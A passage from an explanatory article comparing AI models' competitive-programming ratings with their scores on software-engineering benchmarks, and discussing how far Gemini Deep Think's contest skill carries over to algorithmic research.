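| LiveCodeBench Pro | – | 2439 | 2393 | 2887 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 80.8% | 76.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | – | 43.3% | 55.6% | 54.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 68.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was 160 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on Codeforces but ahead of it on both software tests for which the table has results. GPT-5.2 was slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro on LiveCodeBench Pro but 12 percentage points ahead on SWE-Bench Pro. The research group Epoch AI also found Claude ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, by 79% to 73%. On MirrorCode, another software benchmark, Claude scored 33%, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9%.

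Still, the two skills are somewhat related. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than its predecessor in every row where both have a result. Better training or a better base model can raise both contest and software scores, even if models from different companies rank differently on the two. With so few models, the table can only show that a higher contest rating does not guarantee better software engineering.

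Google reports testing Deep Think itself on RE-Bench, a machine learning engineering benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale adjusted to human performance. In one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. That task is closer to contest programming than most software work is, because the goal is to reduce a program's measured running time.

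By autumn 2026, leading models could solve nearly all the tasks in some automatically checked software benchmarks, including about 99% of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Other tests remained difficult. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts wrote engineering tasks for codebases the models did not know. The median task had an average score of 46.2% across seven models, and on nine tasks even the best model averaged below 50%.

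*sudo L7* (2026) tests models on work at the level of a senior "staff engineer". An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion that the graders consider essential. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked eighth of 19 models and passed 16.7% of the time. The strict rule lowers the scores, but engineering work is often just as strict, because a change that is right in most respects can still be unusable.

### Does it carry over to research on algorithms?

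Research on algorithms resembles contest programming more closely. In both, the task is often to find a faster way to solve an exactly defined problem, and a plausible answer may be wrong. The big difference is that someone has already solved the contest problem. Contestants know that a fast enough solution exists, and they can get an idea of what it looks like from the limits. In Colouring Game, they can tell from the limit of 500,000 cells that checking every split of every stretch is too slow and that there must be a shortcut.

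Deep Think's research record is the most direct evidence. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), published the day before Google reported the Codeforces rating, describes work with experts on 18 research problems. One was a 2015 conjecture about algorithms that process items as they arrive. It held that copying an arriving item is always less valuable than moving the original. Experts had tried for a decade to prove it, and Deep Think found a counterexample with three items.

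Finding a small counterexample to a plausible rule is also a common contest skill. Other results relied more on broad knowledge. For example, Deep Think made progress on Max-Cut, a classic problem about splitting networks, by using tools from an unrelated branch of continuous mathematics.

But the conditions were much more favourable than in the Codeforces test. Experts guided the work and checked the results. The researchers also used "balanced prompting", asking for a proof and a refutation at the same time so that the model does not simply confirm what the question suggests. Contestants rarely risk being misled in this way, because they can trust the problem statement.

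Deep Think also did worse on problems closer to research than on contest problems. It scored up to 90% on a set of olympiad-level proofs but about 38% on Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises. Aletheia, a research agent built on Deep Think, worked through 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures and solved four on its own. Luong and Mirrokni did not classify any of the mathematical results as a major advance.

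Even so, Deep Think's counterexample to the 2015 conjecture is evidence that AI can solve some algorithmic problems that no one has solved before. Experts had been trying to prove the conjecture, so Deep Think apparently had no known answer to reproduce.

Both results could still be checked exactly, as Codeforces solutions can. Exact checking makes contests a demanding test, because a persuasive but wrong solution gets no credit. It also makes them unusually favourable to AI, because developers can train a model on millions of attempts and automatically reward the correct ones.

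Much other work has no such check. Google presented the upgraded Deep Think as a tool for research in which problems often lack a single correct solution and the data are messy or incomplete. Codeforces problems are exactly specified, so the 3455 rating is little evidence of how well Deep Think handles that kind of research.
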